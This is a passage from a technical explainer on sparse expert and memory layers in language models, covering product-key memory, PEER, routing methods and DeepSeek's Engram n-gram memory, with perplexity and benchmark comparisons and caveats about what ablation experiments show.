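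The same caution applies to a sparse student. If it reproduces a layer's output for "the Louvre" with 256 neurons, those neurons are enough to do what this one layer does for that token, but other layers may contain the same information, and attention may supply part of it. In the MoWE model, for instance, the prediction of "degrees" barely depended on the four coordinates that Mankash and colleagues traced.

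Researchers could test whether a student's experts hold a fact by switching off the experts it uses for that fact's subject, then comparing the result with switching off equally active experts it uses for other subjects. If only the first change removed the fact, and it left related facts intact, those experts would be specific to that fact. This would show where the student stores the fact, but not where the original layer does.

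### Layers designed as memories

Some layers are designed as memories, with an explicit address for every entry. Product-key memory, which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches a very large table using the same row-and-column scoring as PEER. Each half of the query is compared with its own list of keys, and an entry's score is the sum of two match scores, one from each list.

The search for the k best entries is exact. If an entry uses a key from the first list that is not among that list's k best, then at least k other keys in the list score higher. Combining each of them with the entry's key from the second list gives k better entries, so the entry can't be in the top k. The memory therefore only has to check the k² combinations of the k best keys from each list.

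The pairwise ANDs suit this design well. A pair's score is the sum of its two features, so a router could use two lists of 1,000 values to find the active pairs among half a million, as long as it excluded pairs of a feature with itself. A large number of hidden experts may not require a large router if their addresses have this kind of structure.

The table compares what different layers use as an address and what they retrieve.

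| Layer | Address | What it retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed-forward layer | None; it computes every neuron | Fixed vectors, scaled by the input |
| Product-key memory | Sum of two key matches | Fixed vectors, scaled by their scores |
| PEER | Sum of two key matches | Single neurons, which the input then activates |
| Standard MoE layer | Router score | Small networks |
| Engram | The last few tokens of the text | Fixed vectors, scaled by the context |

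Liu, Dettmers and colleagues compared several kinds of address by training language models from scratch. They replaced 4 of the 24 feed-forward layers in a 355-million-parameter model with sparse layers, raising the total to about 858 million. In every model below, 4,096 neurons contribute to each sparse layer's output for each token, as many as in the dense layer it replaced. Perplexity is averaged over a varied collection of text outside the training data.

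| Selection method | Neurons per block | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | – | 16.96 |
| Switch Transformer's learned router | 4,096 | 16.45 |
| Product keys | 1 | 16.06 |
| Random table indexed by the current token | 4,096 | 15.75 |
| Random table indexed by the current token | 1 | 15.35 |
| Average of each block's keys | 64 | 14.80 |
| Every neuron's own key | 1 | 14.69 |

The most accurate method computes every key, which raised training computation by 57%. Liu, Dettmers and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the keys in each block, which adds less than 1%. But with blocks of 4,096 neurons, averaging gave a perplexity of 16.44, hardly better than the dense model.

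ExpertWeaver builds its router in the same way, from the average gate vector of each group, but trained dense models lost a lot of accuracy when Zhao and colleagues applied it to them. The two results are compatible because the neurons in a block can adapt during training with this router until their average is useful for selecting the block, whereas dense training doesn't encourage this.

The random tables assign neurons to each vocabulary token by chance, yet they still reduce perplexity by up to 1.6. An expert layer built into a model can therefore do well even if its groups match no natural division of the task, as long as it gives different tokens different weights and those weights are trained.

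### Engram and the division between memory and reasoning

Engram, which Cheng and colleagues developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, goes further and uses the text itself as the address. It first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation. It then uses several hash functions to turn the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers in large tables. Different sequences may share a row, but they are unlikely to share all their rows. Engram joins the rows it finds into one vector e.

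Two learned matrices turn e into a key and a value. With h for the token's current vector and norm for a rescaling step, the layer adds to h the value multiplied by

sigmoid(norm(h)·norm(key)/√d).

This gate is close to zero when the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context. For instance, a table entry for "Wales" could refer to the country or to a royal title. Because the addresses depend only on the text, the computer can fetch the rows before the layer needs them. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory slowed a model by less than 3%.

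Cheng and colleagues asked how a model should divide its capacity between experts and memory. They kept the total and active parameters fixed and moved some of the inactive ones from routed experts to Engram. The loss was lowest with 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters in Engram and rose when the share was much larger, so lookup is a useful addition to computation in these models but can't replace it. In the larger of two test settings, the best split reduced the loss from 1.725 to 1.711.

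They then trained two 26.7-billion-parameter models on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 routed experts per layer, and the other had 55 plus an Engram memory of 5.7 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Subject | Experts only | Experts and Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts about people and things | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 28.3 | 30.7 |
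| MMLU | Exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 |

Two of Engram's smallest gains are on PopQA and TriviaQA, although one would expect a memory to help most with recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that Engram frees the early layers from recognising common phrases. They cite an earlier analysis of an ordinary model, which needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales". With Engram, predictions settled in earlier layers, and the vectors at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it. Their explanation is plausible, but similar vectors don't prove that the later layers do more reasoning, and the comparison uses only one training run per model.

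When Engram was switched off after training, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual questions but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge. They also warn that the rest of the model never learned to work without Engram, so they concentrate on the two kinds of task with the clearest results.

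In the benchmark comparison, however, the model without Engram answers almost as many trivia questions, so experts can store these facts too. The gates also open mostly at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great". Engram may therefore mainly help later layers identify whom or what a question is about, while the experts supply the answer. Removing it would then ruin the answers even if the facts were stored elsewhere. As with ROME, intervening on a component can show that an answer depends on it, but not that the fact is stored there.

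Developers have since used the design at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters in two modules, which look up sequences of two, three and four tokens. The table sizes imply that the model retrieves about 12,000 of these parameters for each token. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) also studies a Qwen model with such a memory.

### From built memories back to dense layers

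Engram's success suggests that ordinary layers spend part of their capacity on looking up common phrases, because a model predicts better when a separate memory looks them up instead. This evidence is indirect, because these models adapted to their memories from the start of training, and because a dense layer receives a single vector in which attention has already mixed information from the surrounding text, rather than a clean list of recent tokens.

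*Deja Vu* provides some evidence that dense layers don't simply look up words. It showed that the neurons OPT needs depend on context as well as the current word, although it didn't test short phrases.

To test more directly what a sparse student learns, one could train it on Boix-Adsera's task with a router that uses only the last one, two or three tokens, as in the random tables and Engram, while its experts still receive the full vector x. If this student matched the original layer nearly as well as one with a normal router, most of the hidden experts' apparent structure would come from common words and phrases. If it did much worse, the address would have to include something the layer learns from the wider context.
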